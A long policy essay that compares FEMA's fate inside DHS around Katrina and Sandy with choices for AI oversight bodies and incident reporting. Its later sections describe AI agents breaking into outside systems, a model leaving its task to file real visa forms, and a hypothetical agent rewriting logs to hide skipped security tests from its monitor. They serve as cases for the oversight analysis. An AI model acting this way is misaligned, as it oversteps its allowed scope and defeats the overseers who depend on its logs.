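This is good evidence for the all-hazards approach, and it suggests that spending on terrorism should have helped with hurricanes. Some of it could have. In fiscal year 2004, federal grants paid for more than $1 billion of equipment that could be used for both, according to a former official in the preparedness office. About $925 million of this went on communications equipment that let different services talk to one another. But during Katrina, wind, flooding and power cuts disabled many of the systems.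 Chertoff told the House committee that the problem was "not an issue of interoperability, but of basic operability". Two emergencies can require the same capability but put very different demands on the equipment.

The grants also encouraged local governments to prepare for attacks first. In the 2005 fiscal year, the three largest terrorism programmes received almost $2.4 billion, compared with about $960 million for all-hazards programmes. As in the multitask model, a local department that wanted money had a reason to focus on the work the grants rewarded. Alabama held about 50 exercises a year, and its officials said federal funding rules required nearly all of them to involve terrorism. These exercises still had some use for natural disasters, because evacuation and shelter are much the same whatever the cause.

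New Orleans had a stronger complaint. Its homeland security director asked for grant money to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues, and was refused. Federal officials said the rules allowed equipment that served for both terrorism and natural disasters, and that local officials sometimes read them too narrowly. GAO's list of disasters and attacks with similar effects pairs floods with the sabotage of dams and dikes, so an official could have approved the boats on terrorism grounds.

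GAO concluded that the department's national response plan, command system and preparedness goal all supported an all-hazards approach. A year before Katrina, Roberts had similarly argued that FEMA had largely kept its focus on natural disasters because its good reputation helped it resist pressure to change. For example, when planners replaced the familiar all-hazards procedures in a 2003 draft, state and local officials objected so strongly that the department reversed the change.

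Both were largely right about FEMA's stated mission, but neither measured whether the agency could still carry it out. In June 2004, FEMA's senior field coordinators warned Brown that the national response teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". Teams that once had 125 to 175 members shrank to about 25. An agency can keep its official purpose while losing the people and training it needs, so mission statements are a poor test of mission lock-in.

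### What the inquiries found

Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005 and killed more than 1,000 people. The House committee found that FEMA's response was in some respects larger than any before it, but still far too small. In Mississippi, FEMA had to fill posts with Forest Service employees and firefighters from other cities. The committee concluded that the agency's problems with staffing, training and organisation had made an inadequate response to such a storm "all but inevitable".

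The Senate committee spread the blame more widely in *Overview*, a list of 24 conclusions. About 100,000 people in New Orleans were thought to have no way of leaving on their own. The city had promised to help residents without transport evacuate, but its plan didn't explain how. Louisiana's transportation department had accepted responsibility for arranging evacuation transport but had done nothing to prepare. Two major drainage canals failed at their foundations, and officials from different agencies had never agreed who would repair the levees in an emergency.

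Federal officials had also missed a chance to prepare. In 2004 they began a planning exercise with state and local officials, "Hurricane Pam", which anticipated most of Katrina's effects, but the resulting plans were still incomplete when Katrina struck. The committee criticised Brown for poor leadership and for deliberately failing to keep Chertoff informed, and criticised Chertoff for accepting reassurances without question.

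*Transforming National Preparedness*, a chapter of the White House's own review, says Katrina was more destructive than any previous natural disaster in the United States. The administration had an obvious reason to emphasise the storm's scale, since it was defending its record, but the House committee also thought FEMA might have coped with a smaller disaster.

### Whether the terrorism mission caused the failure

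Some of FEMA's weaknesses in 2005 were much older than DHS.

| Weakness in August 2005 | When it appeared | Link to the terrorism mission |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable reserve workforce | Known since at least 1992 | None shown |
| Leaders with little disaster experience | A problem in 1992, and again from 2001 | None shown |
| Small, untrained national response teams | By 2004 | Indirect: DHS refused money for them |
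| Weaker ties with state officials | After the grants moved in 2004 | Direct |

Twelve studies since 1992 had found problems with the temporary employees FEMA relied on in large disasters. Brown joined the agency in February 2001, before the September 11 attacks, and most of his senior aides had no experience with emergencies. The terrorism mission can't have created these problems, although a department more focused on natural disasters might have fixed them sooner.

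The evidence about the response teams is mixed. They held three or four major exercises after the September 11 attacks, more than before, so the fear of terrorism may at first have helped them. Funding then stopped, and the inquiries showed that DHS refused to restore it. They did not show that the department spent the money on terrorism instead.

The transfer of the grants is therefore the strongest argument against the terrorism mission. Herman Leonard and Arnold Howitt of Harvard told senators that separating preparedness from response could produce plans that responders were unable to carry out. The Senate committee agreed that the transfer was a mistake. But better relations with Louisiana would not have repaired the canals, and state and city officials shared responsibility for the lack of evacuation transport.

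Defenders of DHS can point out that FEMA also failed after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent. That failure shows that FEMA could fail outside DHS, but it is weaker evidence that security work does no harm, because more than a third of FEMA's staff had security duties at the time. Inexperienced political appointees were a problem during both Andrew and Katrina, so we can't separate the effects of the security mission from those of poor leadership by comparing the two failures.

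The storm's size is a better defence. FEMA had to run three state operations at once, and one of its senior coordinators in Louisiana said the agency had never been organised for very large responses. Witt's FEMA might also have been overwhelmed. But the storm's size does not explain why so many posts were empty and the response teams untrained before it formed.

The Senate committee concluded that later decisions by DHS leaders had harmed FEMA, but that joining the department had not. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also considered many criticisms of the merger unfounded. Knapp, in a law review note, disagrees, arguing that the department's security focus undermines disaster work and leaves FEMA's budget open to diversion. The committee's distinction is fair but understates how much the merger mattered, because the merger gave Ridge the power to move the grants. Brown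 objected in September 2003, and Ridge overruled him. The director of an independent agency could have taken the dispute to the president as Ridge's equal.

The terrorism mission probably made FEMA's response to Katrina worse, mainly by weakening its ties with the states and making local flood preparations harder to fund. But FEMA would probably have handled the hurricane badly even without that mission. In *Private Choices, Public Harms*, Roberts similarly describes the tension between security and other missions as one of several pressures on disaster agencies, along with politicisation and deference to the states.

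### The Coast Guard in the same department

The Coast Guard joined DHS at the same time as FEMA and performed very well in Katrina. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2006) reports that the Coast Guard saved more than 33,500 of an estimated 60,000 stranded people. According to a U.S. Senate hearing, it had moved crews and equipment to an inland military base before the storm, so they escaped the flooding and could begin rescues while the hurricane was still over the coast.

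David Walker, the head of GAO, used this comparison to argue that FEMA's leadership and resources mattered more than its place in the department. The Coast Guard's record disproves the simplest argument against DHS, that a department focused on terrorism always ruins its agencies' other work. But it doesn't show that DHS treated FEMA well, because the two agencies joined on different terms. The Homeland Security Act required DHS to keep the Coast Guard's functions and capabilities intact. FEMA had no comparable protection and lost most of its preparedness grants within about a year.

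The Coast Guard also had advantages that would have helped it in any department. Career officers run it, so a president can't easily fill its senior posts with campaign staff. Its crews rescue people all year and can use the same boats and helicopters to patrol for smugglers or terrorists, so the new mission fitted its existing work better than it fitted FEMA's. FEMA mainly coordinates other organisations, which is hard to practise alone and depends on knowing state and local officials.

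### The Post-Katrina Act and Hurricane Sandy

Brown and the field coordinators were not alone in noticing FEMA's decline. In April 2005, the president of the state emergency managers' association told Congress that FEMA was relying on earlier programmes and would eventually fail. None of this changed the department's plans. Between Katrina and April 2006, members of Congress introduced nine bills to reorganise federal emergency management, seven of which would have made FEMA independent again (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

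Congress kept FEMA in DHS but gave it much more protection. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 returned most preparedness work to FEMA. It also required FEMA's head to have emergency management experience, let that person advise the president directly, and barred the DHS secretary from substantially reducing the agency's functions. The law gave FEMA a mission that covers "all hazards, including natural disasters, acts of terrorism, and other man-made disasters", as quoted by the Center for Progressive Reform. Much of this restored in law what Witt had achieved through good management and political skill.

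Hurricane Sandy tested the changes in October 2012, when it flooded parts of New York and New Jersey. FEMA, now led by Craig Fugate, who had run Florida's emergency agency, sent staff and supplies before the storm arrived. DHS also lent FEMA more than 1,000 employees from its other agencies, through a reserve force that the 2006 law had required. The Senate committee had hoped for this kind of help when it opposed taking FEMA out of the department. Survivors complained about housing and slow aid, but the response did not break down as it had in 2005.

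| | Andrew, 1992 | Katrina, 2005 | Sandy, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA's position | Independent | Inside DHS | Inside DHS |
| Main preparedness work | In FEMA | Mostly elsewhere in DHS | In FEMA |
| Leaders' emergency experience | Little | Little | Extensive |
| Federal response | Poor | Poor | Much better |

Experienced leadership is the only one of these conditions that matches the results in all three storms. Three cases are too few to prove that leadership explains the results, and Sandy was an easier test because it killed far fewer people and left state and city governments able to function. But FEMA's response to Sandy shows that the agency could recover without leaving DHS.

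FEMA took years to recover. Congress acted 13 months after Katrina, and most of the preparedness work returned to FEMA in 2007, more than three years after Ridge moved the grants. In 2008 the agency was still rebuilding the staff and systems it needed for a catastrophe, and Sandy came four years later. Witt moved faster in 1993, partly because he could reorganise the agency before Congress changed the law. Both reforms followed a nationally televised failure.

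Neither reform was permanent. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) interviewed former FEMA leaders, the agency was again facing staff cuts and questions about its place in DHS. Smart Cities Dive reports that an advocacy group found three of FEMA's top four posts vacant and a tenth of the agency's core disaster workforce gone. The group campaigns on disaster safety, so it has a reason to stress the worst figures. Congress wrote its experience requirement to keep unqualified people out of FEMA's top job, but the requirement can't make a president fill the agency's vacancies.

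## Broad and narrow mandates for AI oversight bodies

After Hurricane Katrina, Congress gave FEMA responsibility for all hazards but left it in a department created to prevent terrorism. Governments face a similar choice about AI. They can put every AI risk under one body, create a body for a single threat, or have several specialised bodies share functions such as incident reporting and testing. The United States has drifted towards shared functions, and nearly everything its federal agencies ask of AI developers about misalignment is voluntary.

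### One body, specialised bodies or shared functions

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of the UK Parliament, called for a "single, independent AI oversight body" with a statutory basis, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. A single body is attractive mainly because people could report an event without first having to classify it correctly. When GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files, users saw a faulty product, while OpenAI had already described the pattern as misalignment. A single body could take both accounts and decide later what had happened.

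A broad mandate doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on misalignment, though. The committee was responding to problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, which have victims who complain. A model that deceives its developer may produce no complaints, so a single body could spend years on other problems without getting to it. FEMA under James Lee Witt had a mandate for all hazards but still favoured those it dealt with most often.

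A body founded only for misalignment could not neglect it in this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also gives a reason to assign hard-to-measure work to separate staff. But such a body would depend on other agencies to recognise cases and pass them on, and the CIA's handling of Khalid al-Mihdhar shows how easily this can fail. It would also have to compete with misuse teams for the cyber specialists they already employ.

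Shared functions are meant to keep oversight bodies specialised without making companies report the same event many times. American cybersecurity has had this problem for years. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Ampyx Cyber, describes how one cyber incident at a power or water company can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. AI developers may soon face the same problem. If an event met every definition, a listed American developer could have 72 hours to report it in New York and Illinois, four business days to tell investors, five days to tell the EU's AI Office and 15 days to tell California.

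The federal government has been slow to set up a shared channel for reporting cyber incidents. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), provides for a single mandatory regime under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies that run critical infrastructure would have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule to existing requirements. In November the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). A shared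 channel for misalignment is unlikely to come quickly if one for a well-understood problem takes more than four years.

Sharing can also spread one agency's blind spots to the others. Suppose a single well-staffed body would mistake a misalignment case for an ordinary software fault 20% of the time, and three smaller agencies would each do so 40% of the time. If the three read the original records and judge independently, all three make the mistake in only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of cases. If they all rely on one summary written by a shared office, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and all three could be wrong in as many as 40% of cases. Agencies should therefore share the original records as well as any summary. Even then, an agency that recognises the problem has to persuade the others.

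Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting duties to the public purposes they serve. For AI agents, a report meant to protect other victims must provide the attacker's internet addresses within hours, while one meant to reveal a model's tendencies must include transcripts of its reasoning but can arrive weeks later and keep most of its value. A single form could serve both purposes only if it were designed for both.

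Most countries already have organisations that could receive such reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This suggests that many governments need working reporting channels more than another agency. The assessment relied on public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

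### The federal testing centre and its changing names

The American government tests AI models through a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to prioritise demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In January 2026, NIST (2026) summarised the centre's work as testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI systems. Neither description mentions misalignment.

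CAISI's testing followed these priorities. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from a user's task. That result is useful for security, but it measures how easily an outsider can turn an agent against its user, not what the agent does when nobody interferes.

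A focus on demonstrable risks probably favoured misuse in 2025, when much of the evidence about misalignment came from laboratory experiments. Officials can now cite the 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal as demonstrated misalignment risks. CAISI's instructions therefore no longer justify leaving misalignment out, though they don't justify putting it first either.

Work on incident response brought CAISI closer to the subject of misalignment. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST, including CAISI, to help build AI into incident response standards. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's reasoning, which was to limit the effects on critical services and infrastructure "if systems fail", a phrase that describes accidents. NIST's report on the workshop that Raunak and Cihon addressed in May 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*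 (2026), has a wider scope. It covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions", and this last category could include the actions of a misaligned model.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump instructed federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The centre has therefore changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

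### Incidents in which the AI system is the source

On 16 October 2026 the centre, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The NSA had already set up its own Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). The joint document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), contains the nearest thing to an official American definition of misalignment.

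The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines its operator's limits on the task or safeguards for human oversight. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies also define a "control near miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. California's law and the EU's AI Act largely lack this kind of trigger, which is based on the agent's behaviour and includes near misses.

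It is also a change for CISA. In 2024 CISA ran an exercise with more than 50 experts at a Microsoft site in Virginia. SecurityWeek reported that it concerned incidents that endanger an AI system, the systems connected to it or the information they hold. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, published by CISA, describes a second exercise, which tested a draft guide to cooperation on AI security incidents. In these exercises, the AI system was mainly something to protect. In the 2026 practices, the agencies separate cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source.

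*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. This would not count as an incident under a definition based on hacking, but it does under the October definition because the model left its assigned task and acted on a live government process.

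The practices themselves are sensible, and several address failures from the summer:

- Agents should communicate only through intended channels, which OpenAI's message-board agents did not.
- Companies should restrict network access, where possible to a list of approved destinations. The UK AI Security Institute left internet access open in its July tests.
- Security staff should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in a system's configuration frequently.
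- Companies should open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, such as the moderator of a hijacked wiki.

Hoefer adds that the agencies want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting an agent.

The agencies built much of this on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance and matched many of the practices to established security controls, so a company's security team can start work without learning a new system. But Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, considers that frameworks such as NIST's incident response guide do not adequately cover situations peculiar to AI, including decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that a company unable to tell how far a problem extends may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. NIST lists updating the guide as a future task.

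Two parts of the definition could cause problems. The agencies have not settled how severe an action must be to count as "significant", and list severity scores as future work. They also exclude actions that an adversary caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads. This keeps ordinary hacking out of the misalignment statistics, but an investigator must first find out whether anybody instructed the agent. The Hugging Face attack would have been hard to classify, because many agents joined after reading messages from other agents. It should still count, since no operator or outside attacker ordered it, but a company that preferred a different label could argue that the later agents were following instructions.

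Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. But victims have no right to any of this if the developer declines, and those who don't know whose agent broke in can't ask for it.

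### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has separately made agreements with company leaders. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Fischer and Presta, the companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

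The Accord has some bearing on misalignment. Its commitments, according to The Straits Times, include protections against unintended system access, which are relevant to the summer's break-ins. Internal monitors and outside auditors could also look for deception if instructed to. Reuters reported in early December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will probably matter more than the Accord itself, because an auditor who checks only for stolen weights and weak passwords will not find a model that falsifies its logs.

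Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The argument for this approach is speed. The companies signed in September and are due to have auditors by December, whereas CISA's cyber rule is still unfinished after more than four years. The weakness is that a company can leave a voluntary agreement as soon as complying becomes expensive.

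On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The other leaders are Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority.

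After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, its leaders nevertheless demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and said that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Misalignment belongs under the last of these, so the study will at least cover it. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

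A demand for immediate disclosure addresses only part of the delay. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even if Anthropic had told them within an hour of detecting it, the police would have waited about two months, and only better monitoring or regular reviews of old records would have shortened that wait.

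The Force gave the job of designing the reporting system to Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The department has some advantages for this work, with its engineers, secure networks and long experience handling secrets. Companies might also tell the department things about their models that they would not want to publish.

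But the department focuses on foreign adversaries, and the system's description reflects this. According to Stan, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak requires a person who wants to get round a model's safety rules, and breaches and hacks usually start with a person too. Misalignment would often have to be reported under "other issues", much as OpenAI's email about a rogue agent reached Services Australia as a security vulnerability report. Michael could easily fix this by adopting the definition of a control incident that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after the Force's first meeting, and giving such incidents their own heading.

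The Force's membership may also discourage developers from being candid. Hoefer warns that a candid incident report could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Ferguson's commission can take companies to court for misleading customers about safety, so a developer's lawyers would think carefully before sending the Force a full account. NIST, like NASA in the aviation reporting system, has no such enforcement role. The government might learn more if developers sent detailed records to NIST's centre and only short alerts to the Force.

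### A deception report at each body

Suppose a developer uses an agent to maintain its internal software and a second model to monitor the agent's logs. An engineer discovers that for nine days the agent rewrote parts of the logs to hide that it was skipping required security tests. No data left the company, and skipping the tests turns out to have made no difference. The incident is still a very useful early warning, because the agent defeated the system meant to catch misconduct.

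Under the October practices, this is a control incident because nobody instructed the agent to alter the logs and the alterations compromised a measure for human oversight. The developer should notify the government under these practices, but may decline to do so.

California's law comes closest to creating a duty. The agent deceived its developer to subvert monitoring, outside any test designed to elicit deception. But the developer would still have to conclude that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it could easily decide that skipping tests did not materially increase the risk of 50 deaths. The result would probably be the same under the New York and Illinois laws, which Fischer and Presta say take effect at the beginning of 2027 and use essentially California's definition.

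Older federal laws mostly apply when something causes harm or affects investors. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so the rule may soon apply to it. But a company could reasonably decide that nine days of altered logs would not affect its share price, or that they were not a cybersecurity incident. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

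| Body | Must the developer tell it? | Would its staff understand the report? | Could it order the developer to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, California | Only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful, given how it read the Hugging Face breach | No, but the attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to report |
| EU AI Office | Probably not, because there was no harm | Probably | Yes, if the AI Act covers the model |
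| NIST's centre | No, though the practices ask for notice | Yes, if it gets the logs | No |
| NSA and CISA | No, though the practices ask for notice | The security side, at least | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Its leaders demand it, without a law behind them | Depends on Michael's system | No |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Only a public company, and only for a material cybersecurity incident | Unlikely | Only on disclosure to investors |
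| Federal Trade Commission | No | Unlikely without outside help | Possibly, if the developer misled customers |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes | No |
| The developer's board | Depends on company rules and how it applies the Accord | Varies | Yes |

The British institute and NIST's centre are the most likely to understand the report, but neither can issue orders. The AI Office in Brussels is the only public body in the table that would probably both understand the report and have the power to act on it, though it would probably not hear about it unless it happened to ask. Even then, the developer could argue that the Act exempts unreleased models.

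The developer's board is in the strongest position because it can see everything and stop the agent the same day. But the board also answers to shareholders, who may lose money if the company withdraws its best model, and the Accord gives no public body the power to overrule the board. The outside auditors might help if they reported such findings to the government as well as to the company that pays them.

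The answers would change if someone had been harmed, though perhaps less than expected. If the agent had broken into another company, the developer would have had stronger reasons to report it, and in Europe it would probably have had a duty to. Punishing anyone would still be difficult. Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an AI system acts by itself there may be no clear person to charge. Merken and Scarcella describe another route, in which prosecutors argue that the company created the system recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

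### Whether the proposals would change the answers

Several proposals would give governments more information or more power. The table applies four of them to the same altered logs.

| Proposal | Would a government learn of the deception? | Could it order a response? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill on reporting dangerous behaviour | Yes, if the developer complied | Not through a reporting duty alone |
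| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Only if the commerce secretary asked | The secretary could seek evidence of precautions |
| Amodei's plan for frontier developers | Probably, through evaluators inside the company | Yes, it could block risky training |
| Manchester Compact | Only if countries put its principle of disclosure into practice | Only under national law |

The bill on dangerous behaviour fits the example best because the altered logs are the kind of conduct it covers. It would require AI companies to report conduct such as attempts to evade human oversight, and according to Merken and Scarcella its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would have to define an attempt, since agents often take odd steps that look evasive but have an innocent cause. The October definition of a control incident would be a good starting point because companies are already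 learning to apply it.

Under the Senate proposal, AI companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could seek evidence of this. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the secretary could have NIST's centre examine the evidence. That would combine technical knowledge and legal power in one department, which no current American arrangement does. But the secretary would have to know what to ask for, so a duty of care would work much better alongside a reporting duty than in place of one.

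Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most demanding proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause. The evaluators inside the companies would help most in this example, because they might learn of the altered logs even if the developer did not want to report them.

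Amodei would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would help only if somebody searched the records during the wait, and the detection delays of 2026 give a rough idea of what they could catch. OpenAI found the Medicare breach within 54 days, so a similar problem that began on the first day would have surfaced even during a 60-day wait. Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to find Claude's attacks on three organisations, so even 90 days might not have been long enough to find them.

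David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. His suspicion is reasonable, since a large developer can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a new rival can. But it supports limiting the rules to the most capable models more than it supports rejecting them, because the power to block training would mainly affect companies like Anthropic.

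Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", a set of international principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The emphasis on human control puts misalignment near the centre of the proposal, which is unusual. A compact could also help with cross-border incidents, where the developer, the victim and the best investigators may be in three different countries. But Burnham indicated that the international agreement should come before a dedicated British law, so the UK institute may have no power to demand anything for some time.

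Australia faced a real incident before it had settled any of this. Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown on AI after the Medicare breach. OpenAI has apologised and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Australia could prevent some of the delay by itself. A staffed contact point for AI incidents, with a direct line to its AI Safety Institute, might have removed most of the nine-day delay within the government. To shorten the 29 days that OpenAI took to send the email, Australia would need either a law that applies to an American company or an agreement with a government that has such a law.
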